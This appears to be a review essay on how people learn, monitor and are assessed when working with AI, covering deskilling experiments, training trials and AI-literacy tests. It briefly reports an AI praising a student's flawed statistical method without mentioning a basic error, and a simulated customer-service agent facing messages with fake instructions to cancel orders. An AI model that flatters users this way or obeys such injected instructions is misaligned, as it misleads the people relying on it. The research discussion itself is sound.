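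Adults with programming experience can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to them. Most of the programmers were junior, according to InfoQ (2026). Half could use a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors, which are the skills people need to check AI-written code. The programmers with AI scored 17% lower on the quiz and weren't reliably faster at the tasks.

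Shen and Tamkin also watched every screen recording and found six ways of using the assistant.

| Way of using the assistant | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 min | 65% |
| Handed over all the code | 19.5 min | 39% |
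| Started with questions, then handed over more and more | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 31 min | 24% |

The programmers in the last row took the longest, going back and forth with the assistant, and learned the least, which counts against the idea that dialogue itself teaches people to think. The programmers in the top row also let the AI write the code, but then used the conversation to understand it. If the table is a guide, teachers should care about what students ask, and transcript length would be a bad basis for grades.

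These patterns are only a rough guide, because dividing about 26 people among six of them leaves around four in each. The programmers also chose how to work, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. The researchers told everyone to finish as fast as they could, which encouraged delegation. A programmer who expected to maintain the code for a year might have asked more questions. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap would have closed with further use of the library.

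In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of the competitive programming practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and checked which of them appeared at two major contests that forbid AI. Yao argues that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work even though only one has gained the skill, because one uses AI to add to practice and the other uses it to avoid practice. The patterns fit the idea that contests without AI screen out programmers who use it to avoid practice and admit those who use it to practice more. This evidence is observational, and people who reach elite contests differ from other users in many ways besides how they use AI.

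Losing skill in a subject also makes a person worse at supervising AI in it. Someone who never learns how Trio handles errors is less likely to catch a mistake in AI-written Trio code. Bainbridge warned of this problem with plant operators, but they had at least known how to run the plant by hand at some point.

### Does AI weaken self-monitoring?

Some researchers worry that AI weakens people's habit of monitoring their own thinking across subjects. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, describe how this might happen. A problem that feels hard prompts a person to slow down and check, but a fluent, instant answer removes that signal, so the person accepts the answer and moves on. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) adds that people may hand over planning, monitoring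 and evaluating along with the task, although letting AI do some of the work can also free up attention for learning.

The review by Žnidarič and colleagues reports small to moderate declines in metacognitive awareness and in the accuracy of people's judgements, but only 21 of its 584 empirical papers on digital technology concern AI, and those rely heavily on self-reports. The reviewers deliberately searched for harms and did not assess the studies' quality. Their review is useful as a list of possible harms, but it can't show how common they are or whether benefits outweigh them. It also mentions a large meta-analysis in which ChatGPT improved learning overall, with worse results when people used it for a long time or in place of their own thinking.

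### Lectures and hands-on lessons

If monitoring doesn't develop by itself, teachers could explain the problem or let students experience it. *Experiential Versus Instructional Approaches for Eliciting Metacognitive Awareness in AI-Assisted Learning* (Benazet i Montobbio, Rotter and Hernández-Leo, 2026) compared these two approaches among 126 first-year engineering students in Barcelona. Both groups had a two-hour session on good and bad ways to learn with AI. One group heard a lecture, while the other heard a shorter version and did four exercises.

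Each exercise began with an AI-assisted task, followed by an unrelated distraction and then a similar task without AI. In one, students asked the AI for a complete solution to a computing problem and copied it. In another, they summarised a technical article themselves before asking the AI what they had missed. Students were meant to find out from their own attempts which way of working had taught them something.

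Immediately after the training, the hands-on group reported knowing more about how to use AI well, and engaging with it more, than the lecture group did. Five weeks later, the two groups were level on both. Over those five weeks, the hands-on group's ratings of how well they planned, monitored and adjusted their use of AI had risen gradually, while the lecture group's had not. Benazet i Montobbio and colleagues suggest that people learn a strategy quickly but need practice to apply it.

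That is a sensible idea, but a rise in one group and no reliable rise in the other doesn't establish a difference between them. The students also had five weeks of university in between, and there was no group without a lesson for comparison. The main weakness is that students rated themselves on a questionnaire, so the trial found changes only in what they believed about their knowledge and habits. Some of those changes lasted five weeks, but watching how students used AI for an assignment in week six would have been a better test of whether the lesson worked.

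### Playing the part of a language model

A shorter lesson did change behaviour. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), participants played the part of a language model in training. They predicted missing words, imitated example answers to questions, and then picked the better of two acceptable replies, as a model learns to do from human ratings. A wrong choice raised an on-screen error score. The exercise took about 15 minutes and included examples of stereotypes, manipulation and emotional appeals. A control group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

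The 274 participants then interacted with an AI agent that tried to influence them. It asked some for a donation to a children's charity, tried to get money from others for no stated purpose, and recommended hotels to the rest, with some hotels marked as featured. Participants knew that no real money was involved.

People who had done the exercise rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 out of 70 compared with 51.4. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 on a seven-point scale after the exercise and from 4.91 to 4.54 after the video. Across the three scenarios, the exercise cut the agent's odds of success by 42%. In the scenario with no stated purpose, 32% of the control group agreed to pay, and cutting those odds by 42% would lower that share by only about 10 percentage points, to about 22%. The 42% estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from almost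 no effect to a cut of about two thirds.

The agent succeeded less often in all three scenarios, including the one about the charity. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise may have made people more resistant to persuasion in general, not better at telling honest persuasion from manipulation. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the exercise gave more to the charity and less to the agent with no stated purpose, which hints at a more selective effect. But these groups were small, and the comparison leaves out everyone who refused.

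Literacy didn't explain the effect either. People with higher literacy scores or less trust were no harder to persuade. The examples of manipulation may have caused the effect, in which case a plain talk about persuasion might have worked as well as the role-play. The video didn't cover the same material, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the role-play. The experiment also had no follow-up, and resisting a request for money is fairly different from noticing a missing step in an AI-written plan.

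Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, want schools to make calibrated trust an explicit goal and to teach it by explaining how AI works. They argue that pupils can't know when to rely on a system they don't understand. They cite a review of 126 school activities in which pupils only used a finished model or pressed buttons in almost 60% of entries on the most commonly taught kind of machine learning. In their own teaching framework, pupils might sort animal cards by hand, draw a decision tree and then program it, but they report no trial of it. In the law-school experiments, people who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, so knowing how a model works may not be enough to know when it has gone wrong.

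### Learning from a failure

In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) doubts that explanation can be enough. He wants students to experience an AI's mistakes and flattery in class, where little is at stake. His approach applies inoculation theory, which William McGuire developed in 1961. The theory holds that people resist persuasion better after meeting a weakened version of it and working out a reply, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a disease. Other researchers have since used short videos and a game to help people recognise misinformation.

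In autumn 2025, 57 students took his online course on building software with AI, which Claude co-taught by voice. His wider learning goals include deciding whether to accept an output, verify it or pass the decision to a human expert. Students can accept a birthday poem without checking it, but may need a lawyer to review a contract clause. He expects students to begin with enthusiasm, become disillusioned after a failure that affects them personally, and end up trusting AI for some tasks and checking it on others.

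He describes two students who followed this path. A strong programmer let the AI design a whole application. During a live demonstration, the program ran but silently produced wrong results, which the student called "humiliating". After that, the student used AI to write individual functions but designed the structure and wrote the tests for how the parts worked together. The other student asked for feedback on a statistical method, and the AI praised it without mentioning a basic error that a classmate spotted at once. That student began asking the AI what was wrong with an approach before asking whether it was good.

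Both were sensible changes in behaviour. The second would also help with the flattery that Bo and colleagues' students failed to notice. But Komissarov calls his observations informal and says that knowing the theory may have led him to notice cases that fitted it. He had no control group and did not measure whether students' trust matched the AI's reliability. The two students might have learned the same lesson without a course, from a failed program at work.

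A painful failure could also teach people to distrust AI too much. Someone who stops using it may never see it improve, as Lee and See's account of distrust predicts. The first student avoided this by adding tests, which keep working when a model gets better or worse, whereas a rule such as "never let AI design the structure" could soon be out of date. Embarrassment also seems to have made the lesson memorable for the student. Komissarov considers such a threat to one's confidence essential, but a teacher would have to make sure that it leads students to check AI's work rather than avoid using AI.

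Komissarov suggests that a proper test would randomly assign students to lessons with experience of failure, lessons with explanation only, or no lessons, then observe how they use AI after a delay. The Barcelona study had the first two kinds of lesson but relied on a questionnaire rather than observation. The delay matters because research he cites on inoculation against misinformation found that the effect weakened after about 13 days without a reminder.

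### Feedback on one's own requests

Another approach is to show people how they are using AI while they use it. *Designing Against Deskilling*, cited earlier for evidence on whether its 704 participants could predict their test scores, mainly tested whether feedback could stop people from handing over work they needed to practise.

Adults in Britain practised ten fraction problems, most of them with an assistant that explained the method and gave the full answer only if they asked for it. After each problem, some participants saw three short comments written by an AI. The first described how they had used the assistant, the second explained what that meant for their practice, and the third suggested something to notice about their own understanding. The comments never told anyone how much help to ask for. Other participants earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for no more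 than guidance, and 1 point if they had asked for the full answer. Everyone then took a six-question test without AI.

| Group | Practice problems with a request for the full answer | Correct on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that a person would ask for a full answer on a given problem. People who had just asked for one did so again on the next problem 56% of the time with feedback, compared with 70% without it. On the test, the two groups with feedback averaged about 65%, compared with 60% for the other two groups that had AI. Feedback brought people back to the level of those who had practised without AI, but not clearly above it.

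Points had no reliable effect on either outcome. They made people use the assistant less for everything, including, it seems, guidance that might have helped. *Designing Against Deskilling* suggests that a reward gives people a reason to avoid help but no information about which help is useful.

The effects of feedback are promising but uncertain. The researchers preregistered a test only for improvement, which makes a positive result easier to reach. With the usual two-sided test, both effects would have narrowly missed the conventional threshold for significance. Simply giving people AI did no reliable harm in this trial, unlike in Bastani and colleagues' trial, possibly because people had to ask for full answers and most never did. If the assistant volunteered answers, there would be more for feedback to correct, but the assistant might also be harder to resist.

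On the test, the learning carried over to new problems that needed the same methods. The comments appeared after every problem until the test began, and nobody checked whether the habit of asking for fewer answers would last a week or carry over to another subject or to an assistant that made no comments. The same limit applies to the planning prompts that helped essay writers keep breaking their work into steps.

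Participants used AI more wisely even though, by the earlier measures, feedback didn't make them better judges of their own performance. This poses a problem for a theory in which good use of AI depends on good self-monitoring. People may be able to learn a useful habit, such as trying a problem before asking for the answer, without judging themselves more accurately. The habit may be enough for an employer or a teacher, at least while the tasks and tools stay familiar.

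### Training at work

There is much less evidence on training in workplaces. *Designing Against Deskilling* mentions a field experiment in which access to a language model improved consultants' creative work, particularly for those who used metacognitive strategies. The strategies look valuable, but this finding doesn't show that teaching them would help, because it compares people who already used them with people who didn't. The first group may also have been more careful or more interested in the task.

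Training can also go wrong. At Boston Consulting Group, a short introduction to prompts may have made consultants more willing to use GPT-4 on tasks where it failed. In a better trial, half of a company's staff would learn to plan a task before prompting and to check a sample of the results. Some months later, outsiders would look for errors in everyone's finished work.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply or use AI systems to take measures to give their staff enough AI literacy. The Act, as quoted by Haritz and colleagues, defines this as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" people need to make informed use of AI systems and to be aware of their risks. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy training, so employers need to check which wording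 now applies to them. A lecture and a questionnaire would be the cheapest way to comply with a duty to train staff. In the trials so far, people often rated their knowledge of AI higher after a lesson, but in the only trial that also tested behaviour, those ratings didn't predict what people did.

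## Tests and other ways to assess these skills

There are four main ways to assess how well someone works with AI, and each is open to a different kind of cheating.

| Method | What the person does | What the score reflects | An easy way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Rates statements about their own skill | What they believe about themselves | Tick the highest rating |
| Confidence scoring | Answers questions and states how sure they are of each answer | How well they know which answers are right | State the same moderate confidence every time |
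| Performance with AI | Does a task with an AI system | How good the joint result is | Paste in the task and send back the reply |
| Transcript grading | Works with an AI and hands in the conversation | How they question, check and direct the AI | Ask questions only to impress the grader |

### Questionnaires and knowledge tests

Most tests of AI literacy are questionnaires. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had 288 Taiwanese teachers rate 15 statements from 1 to 5, such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks". The teachers then answered 25 multiple-choice questions. In one, they had to choose which of four tasks suits a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. The right answer was brainstorming new costumes for a video game.

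The teachers' ratings of themselves were only weakly related to their test results. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reports correlations of 0.07 to 0.24 between the parts of the questionnaire and the parts of the test. Some teachers overrated themselves and others underrated themselves, so an employer couldn't correct the ratings by subtracting a fixed amount. Verí also pooled three other studies and found a correlation of 0.055, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.16. All three came from one research programme, and the largest supplied about 77% of the weight, so the exact figure is uncertain.

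Researchers often report a questionnaire's internal consistency, which is high when people who agree with one statement also agree with similar ones. Four parts of one questionnaire for student teachers scored between 0.84 and 0.91, where 1 is the maximum. Such scores don't show that people rate themselves accurately, because a person who always overrates herself also gives consistent answers.

Knowledge tests are more likely to measure something useful. GLAT, a 20-question test of knowledge about generative AI, had an internal consistency of 0.80 among 355 students. Its scores predicted students' performance on tasks with AI better than their ratings of their own ChatGPT skill did. However, knowledge questions go out of date, and a candidate taking the test at home can paste them into a chatbot.

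Asking about habits may work better than asking about skill. Verí describes a 13-statement questionnaire on whether people verify AI output, want to understand it and reflect on how they use it. In research with 1,341 people, those who scored higher judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based tool. However, the participants had little reason to lie, unlike job applicants.

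### Confidence scoring

Suppose Farah and Greg each answer 20 questions with an AI's help, and each gets 14 right. After every answer, they say how sure they are. Greg says 90% every time. Farah says 90% for 13 answers, 12 of which are right, and 40% for the other seven, two of which are right.

| | Greg | Farah |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Average confidence | 90% | 72.5% |
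| Bias | +20 points | +2.5 points |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Discrimination here, as in the law-school experiments, is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has higher confidence. Ties count half. Farah's 14 right and 6 wrong answers make 84 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 60 of them, the two tie in 22, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2, so her score is (60 + 11) ÷ 84, or 0.85. All of Greg's pairs tie, which gives 0.50, the same as guessing.

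The difference matters when they check their work. If each has time to check seven answers, Farah checks the seven she doubts and finds five of her six errors, while Greg has to pick seven at random and finds about two.

If Greg knew that people usually get 70% right, he could cheat by stating 70% every time, which would bring his bias to zero but leave his discrimination at 0.50. Examiners can discourage this with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. Greg scores 0.25, or 0.21 if he switches to 70%, while Farah scores 0.12. But someone who deliberately answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence would get a perfect Brier score of zero, so examiners must also count right answers.

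A 20-question test is too short to measure discrimination well. If Farah had said 90% instead of 40% on one more of her wrong answers, her score would have fallen from 0.85 to 0.76. Longer tests don't fully solve the problem. In 2025, the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev compared 17 measures of metacognition and found that they were very consistent within a set of data, but most gave noticeably different results when people took the test again.

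Better AI makes discrimination even harder to measure. If Farah got 19 of 20 questions right with a stronger model, her discrimination score would depend entirely on how sure she was of the one wrong answer. Examiners would need hundreds of questions, or questions chosen because the AI often gets them wrong. Even then, the test would show whether she knew which answers to doubt, but not whether she could correct them.

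### Performance with AI

The most direct method is to give people a realistic task and an AI system, then mark the result. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) work out what happens when candidates can pass by pasting in the task. They call the success rate of the best such shortcut the question's "AI floor". If people who lack the skill fall back on the shortcut, then

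chance of passing = c + (1 − c) × F

where c is the AI floor and F is the chance that the person can do the part that needs human skill. Suppose F is 80% for one candidate and 40% for another. With no floor, they pass 80% and 40% of the time. With a floor of 50%, they pass 90% and 70% of the time, and with a floor of 90%, 98% and 94%. The test gradually stops telling them apart. For questions of medium difficulty, a floor of 50% means that a test needs three times as many questions to be equally precise, and a floor of 90% means 19 times as many.

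Peh and colleagues tried to write questions with low floors for a commercial test, the SIAA Standard, and ran about 700 simulations of candidates taking shortcuts. Many familiar ways of making a task harder had no effect. The AI detected two conflicting figures in the materials in all ten runs and, when given a draft and its source, corrected every error. Ten of the 16 questions withstood simple pasting by themselves, but only three withstood the strongest shortcuts in every condition.

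Skill at delegating was particularly hard to test. In one simulation, an agent spent a night handling customer messages, some of which demanded refunds or contained fake instructions to cancel orders. The agent refunded nothing and cancelled no orders wrongly, whether its own instructions were careful or only one line long, so a careless candidate would have got the same result as a careful one. Verí found no validated test for individuals that covers the full range of skills needed to supervise agents, such as limiting an agent's permissions, recovering from errors and checking that the agent did what it reports.

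Peh and colleagues deal with shortcuts partly by switching the AI off after candidates submit their work, then asking them what the work contains. They cite research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain code they had submitted. To test checking, they plant errors beside true but surprising statements, so that a candidate who "corrects" everything loses credit. They use a separate program to insert the errors because the AI refused to state falsehoods about the materials. They leave speed out of the score because the fastest candidates would be those who submit the AI's output without reading it.

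These are sensible precautions, but nobody yet knows whether the test predicts good work. The published results come from simulated candidates, and Peh and colleagues work for the institute that is developing the test. Real candidates will mix shortcuts with effort in ways not captured in the simulations. Peh and colleagues suggest comparing scores with supervisors' judgements of candidates' work, which would be a first step.

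### Ability alone and ability with AI

Someone who does well with AI may have done well without it. To separate skill at working with AI from ability without it, *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics or moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone, then nine with either GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B.

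Different people answered different questions, so comparing raw scores would reward those who happened to get easy ones. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates people's ability and questions' difficulty together:

log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty

The statistical model gives each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI, and gives each question two difficulties in the same way. Suppose a question has a difficulty of 0.5 alone and −0.5 with AI. Hana, whose abilities are 1.0 alone and 1.2 with AI, has a 62% chance of answering it correctly alone and an 85% chance with AI. Ivan, whose abilities are 0 and 1.5, is less likely than Hana to answer it correctly alone (38%) but slightly more likely with AI (88%).

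Treating ability with AI and ability without it as separate predicted people's answers better than treating them as one ability. The correlation between the two was 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three. The higher figure is probably more reliable because it is based on better measurements of ability without AI. Even at 0.64, about 59% of the variation in ability with AI is unrelated to ability without it. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers.

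This is the best evidence so far that working with AI takes a distinct skill, but the study can't rank individuals because three questions reveal little about one person. Riedl and Weidmann make no claims about individual scores. Ability with AI may also include patience, since someone who rereads replies and asks again will do better even without any special insight into AI.

Riedl and Weidmann's own explanation is perspective-taking, the ability to work out what somebody else knows and intends. They had AI models rate how much people's prompts considered what the AI knew and could do. People with higher ratings did better when working with AI, but not reliably better when working alone. When a person showed more perspective-taking than usual on a question, the AI's reply tended to be better. Experience with AI can't easily explain that, because a person's experience barely changes from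 one question to the next.

The link is weak, however. Perspective-taking had a correlation of 0.22 with the part of people's ability with AI that was unrelated to their ability alone, so it accounts for about 5% of the differences between people in that part. The ratings also come from the same prompts that produced the AI's replies. A clear prompt may get a good reply even if its writer never thought about what the AI knew, and replies were worse when people had changed more of the question's wording. A better test would be to measure perspective-taking beforehand, in conversations between people, and then check whether those who score higher do better with AI.

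### Grading the transcript

Moldoveanu and Siemens propose grading the transcripts of students' work with an AI agent. A student asked to verify a text would work with the agent to develop questions and challenges whose answers would justify acting on the text. From the transcript, a grader could see whether the student had asked for evidence or accepted the first reply, which may not be clear from the finished work.

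Graders may not agree with one another. When people rated perspective-taking in 120 of the conversations that Riedl and Weidmann studied, the reliability of a single rater was only 0.13, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Reaching 0.7, a common minimum, would require averaging the ratings of about 16 people, according to the usual formula for combining raters. Perspective-taking is unusually hard to judge, and people would probably agree more often on whether a student asked for a source.

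AI graders agreed with each other much more, with a combined reliability of 0.90, but they might all make the same mistakes. Their ratings agreed only moderately with the pooled human ratings (0.42 on one measure and 0.59 on a less strict one). AI graders also did poorly at grading whole conversations in Kobler and colleagues' study of students.

Even a perfectly reliable grader could reward the wrong person. An expert may see at once that an answer is wrong and write the correct one herself, leaving a short, unremarkable transcript, while a beginner might ask ten searching questions and still accept the error. Peh and colleagues avoid some of these problems by checking the record for specific acts, such as putting confidential data into an unapproved tool. Graders can more easily agree on these acts, and a candidate can't make up for them by sounding thoughtful.

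Moldoveanu and Siemens also propose supervised, timed admission tests in which each question follows from the candidate's last answer. A candidate who makes a claim might have to explain how she knows it and how she would test it. This format would make it hard to get help from a second chatbot. But like an oral exam, it tests how well candidates defend their own claims, which is a different skill from noticing that an AI's claim is wrong.

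### Schools and employers

The largest planned test is part of PISA, the OECD's international survey of what 15-year-olds can do. In 2029, PISA will cover media and AI literacy alongside reading, mathematics and science. ACER, the Australian research organisation that will run it, expects to test students in more than 90 countries and economies. A field trial is due in 2028, according to The Educator's *World's biggest education test to assess students on AI literacy*.

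The first draft of the test's framework, *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026), divides this literacy into five competences. Students should be able to act ethically and responsibly, use media and AI tools, evaluate what they find, collaborate, and create. In one short task, they would say when they would use a chatbot. In longer tasks, they would work in a simulated setting with tools such as a chat program and a web browser. In one example, they read a news site, search for other sources using their own keywords, and compare the results in several tabs.

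The test includes the long tasks because students may not do what they say they would do, as Vargas-Madriz and colleagues recognise. A separate questionnaire would cover attitudes, habits and what students have learned at school. PISA compares countries and groups of students, so it needs less precise results for each student than an employer needs for an applicant.

AI may improve enough between the field trial and the results to change the right answer to a question about whether to trust a chatbot with a calculation. If students use a live model, the designers will have to keep it the same for everyone, and it may make too few errors to test their judgement. PISA used scripted computer partners to test collaboration in 2015. A scripted chatbot would be just as consistent, but students would face errors the designers had invented.

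Employers are already hiring for these skills. *AI Fluency is Now Crucial for Hiring Managers* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey in which 95% of respondents listed AI fluency as a requirement. But 37% of organisations set the minimum at "tool awareness", which a candidate might meet by mentioning ChatGPT. Wouter Durville, the head of TestGorilla, the company behind the survey, advises these organisations to ask in more depth how candidates have used AI. That is better than counting the products they name, but candidates can rehearse these answers as easily as any others.

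The survey also found that 53% of hiring managers preferred high AI fluency to deep knowledge of the field, and that 59% of those managers had made a bad AI hire. Mousicos gives no figure for managers with the opposite preference, who may have made just as many bad hires, so the result doesn't show that neglecting expertise leads to worse hiring. TestGorilla sells hiring tests, so it benefits if employers think they are choosing badly. Some coding tests now let candidates use an AI assistant, but Peh and colleagues found no published evidence that such tests are valid.

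An employer could combine several methods cheaply. A candidate could spend an hour on a typical task with the employer's AI system, mark the parts she is least sure of, and then explain the result without the AI. The employer would first have to try the task with the AI alone, and drop the task if the AI passed.

### Is this one ability?

If interactional intelligence is one ability, people who are good at one part of it should tend to be good at the others. Nobody has published a study that measured reliance, confidence, delegation and the handling of frustration in the same people. Riedl and Weidmann found an encouraging correlation of 0.80 between people's estimated ability with AI on questions the AI could solve and their estimated ability on questions it couldn't. But each person answered questions in only one subject, so the study can't show whether someone who works well with AI in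 physics also does so in moral reasoning.

Even if the parts do correlate, general intelligence might be the reason. Suppose that skill at delegating and skill at catching errors have a correlation of 0.40, and that each has a correlation of 0.60 with general intelligence. The correlation left after removing the effect of intelligence is

(0.40 − 0.60 × 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60²) = 0.06

If intelligence explained most of the differences in how well people work with AI, a separate ability would explain almost nothing. To test for such an ability, researchers would have to remove the effects of both intelligence and subject knowledge. Riedl and Weidmann's measure of how well people perform without AI captures some of both, but they used no separate intelligence test.

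The parts may also develop separately. Mikeda (2026) argues in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* that regular use of AI for creative work strengthens some metacognitive abilities and neglects others. People get quick feedback on how a model responds to their requests, so they become good at predicting and steering it, but they get little practice at judging whether the result is original or working out what they learned from it. The paper offers a theory but no new data, and most of its supporting evidence concerns writing and generating ideas. If the theory is right, an experienced user could do very well on one part of a test and badly on another, and a single score would hide the difference.

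The long dispute over emotional intelligence suggests how the argument might develop. The psychologists Peter Salovey and John Mayer proposed it in 1990 as an ability to perceive, understand and use emotions. In 1995, Daniel Goleman's bestseller *Emotional Intelligence* extended the term to qualities such as zeal and persistence. Some researchers then built tests with scored answers and others questionnaires, and the two often gave very different results, as D'Amico and Geraci found among young Italians. In 2015, Dana Joseph and colleagues found that questionnaire scores predicted job performance, but hardly at all once they accounted for personality, intelligence and a few other known influences.

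Ability tests of emotional intelligence held up somewhat better. In 2014, Carolyn MacCann and colleagues found that the abilities these tests measure fit into the standard model of intelligence as one group among several. Emotional intelligence survived as a narrower idea than its popularisers had promised, and it depended on tests with scored answers. Interactional intelligence may have a similar future. Its meaning has already started to shift, since "meta-emotional" came to mean something different within about a year of the first paper.

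A test of skill with AI depends on the model, so it may go out of date sooner than a test of emotional intelligence, which can keep its questions for years because human emotions change little from one decade to the next. In one of Peh and colleagues' questions, the AI made a certain mistake in nine of ten runs, which gave careful candidates a chance to catch it. After the researchers added six facts irrelevant to the human part of the task, the AI made the mistake in only four of ten. A new model could change every question in this way, so Peh and colleagues would treat a change of model as a new version of the test and measure every AI floor again. This takes many runs, because even if a shortcut fails five times in a row, the true floor could still be as high as 45%, and showing that it is below 10% takes 29 failures in a row.

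People's rankings could still stay the same when the model changes, but Riedl and Weidmann couldn't check this because each person used only one model. They found that skill with AI helped most on questions the AI tended to get right, and they expect better models to make the skill more valuable. The opposite could happen on multiple-choice questions, because people's scores would differ little once a model answers nearly everything correctly. Researchers could test the same people with two models and see whether the rankings agree as closely as when they test people twice with the same model. They could then check whether the scores predict the quality of people's work a year later, after accounting for intelligence and job knowledge.

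### Constant assessment

Moldoveanu and Siemens want evaluation to become an "always-on, continuous process" in which an AI tutor judges students by their questions and challenges as they learn. The best argument for this is that it would make scores more reliable. People's performance varies a lot from task to task, so one conversation is weak evidence. If the score from one conversation has a reliability of 0.2, the same formula used for combining raters gives a reliability of 0.71 for the average of 10 conversations and 0.88 for the average of 30.

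But constant assessment could spoil what it measures. Students learn partly by asking basic questions and trying out ideas that turn out to be wrong. If every message may affect their grade, some will hide their confusion, or take it to another chatbot that keeps no record for the teacher. The tutor would also need students to admit what they don't understand, and then grade them on it.

The scores could also be unfair. A student writing in a second language may ask shorter, plainer questions than a fluent classmate who understands less. Someone who has paid for good AI tools at home will know better how to get a useful reply. Peh and colleagues plan to check whether equally able people from different language backgrounds, fields of work and levels of access to AI have the same chance of success. They haven't done so yet, and they suspect that their follow-up questions may favour fluent readers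 and writers.

Continuous monitoring threatens privacy more than an exam does. A student might tell an AI tutor that she is behind because of an illness, and an employee's conversations could include a client's secrets or doubts about a manager. Consent means little if people lose a university place or a job by refusing. Monitoring how people handle frustration would be even more intrusive. The EU's AI Act prohibits systems in workplaces and schools that infer emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons.

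Most of the benefit doesn't require constant monitoring. In the example above, ten conversations that students know will count towards their grade would give a reliability of 0.71. Students could keep the rest private, and a person could review any result that decides whether someone gets a place or a job. Students would probably be more careful than usual in the graded conversations, but they would also be on their guard if the system graded every conversation.
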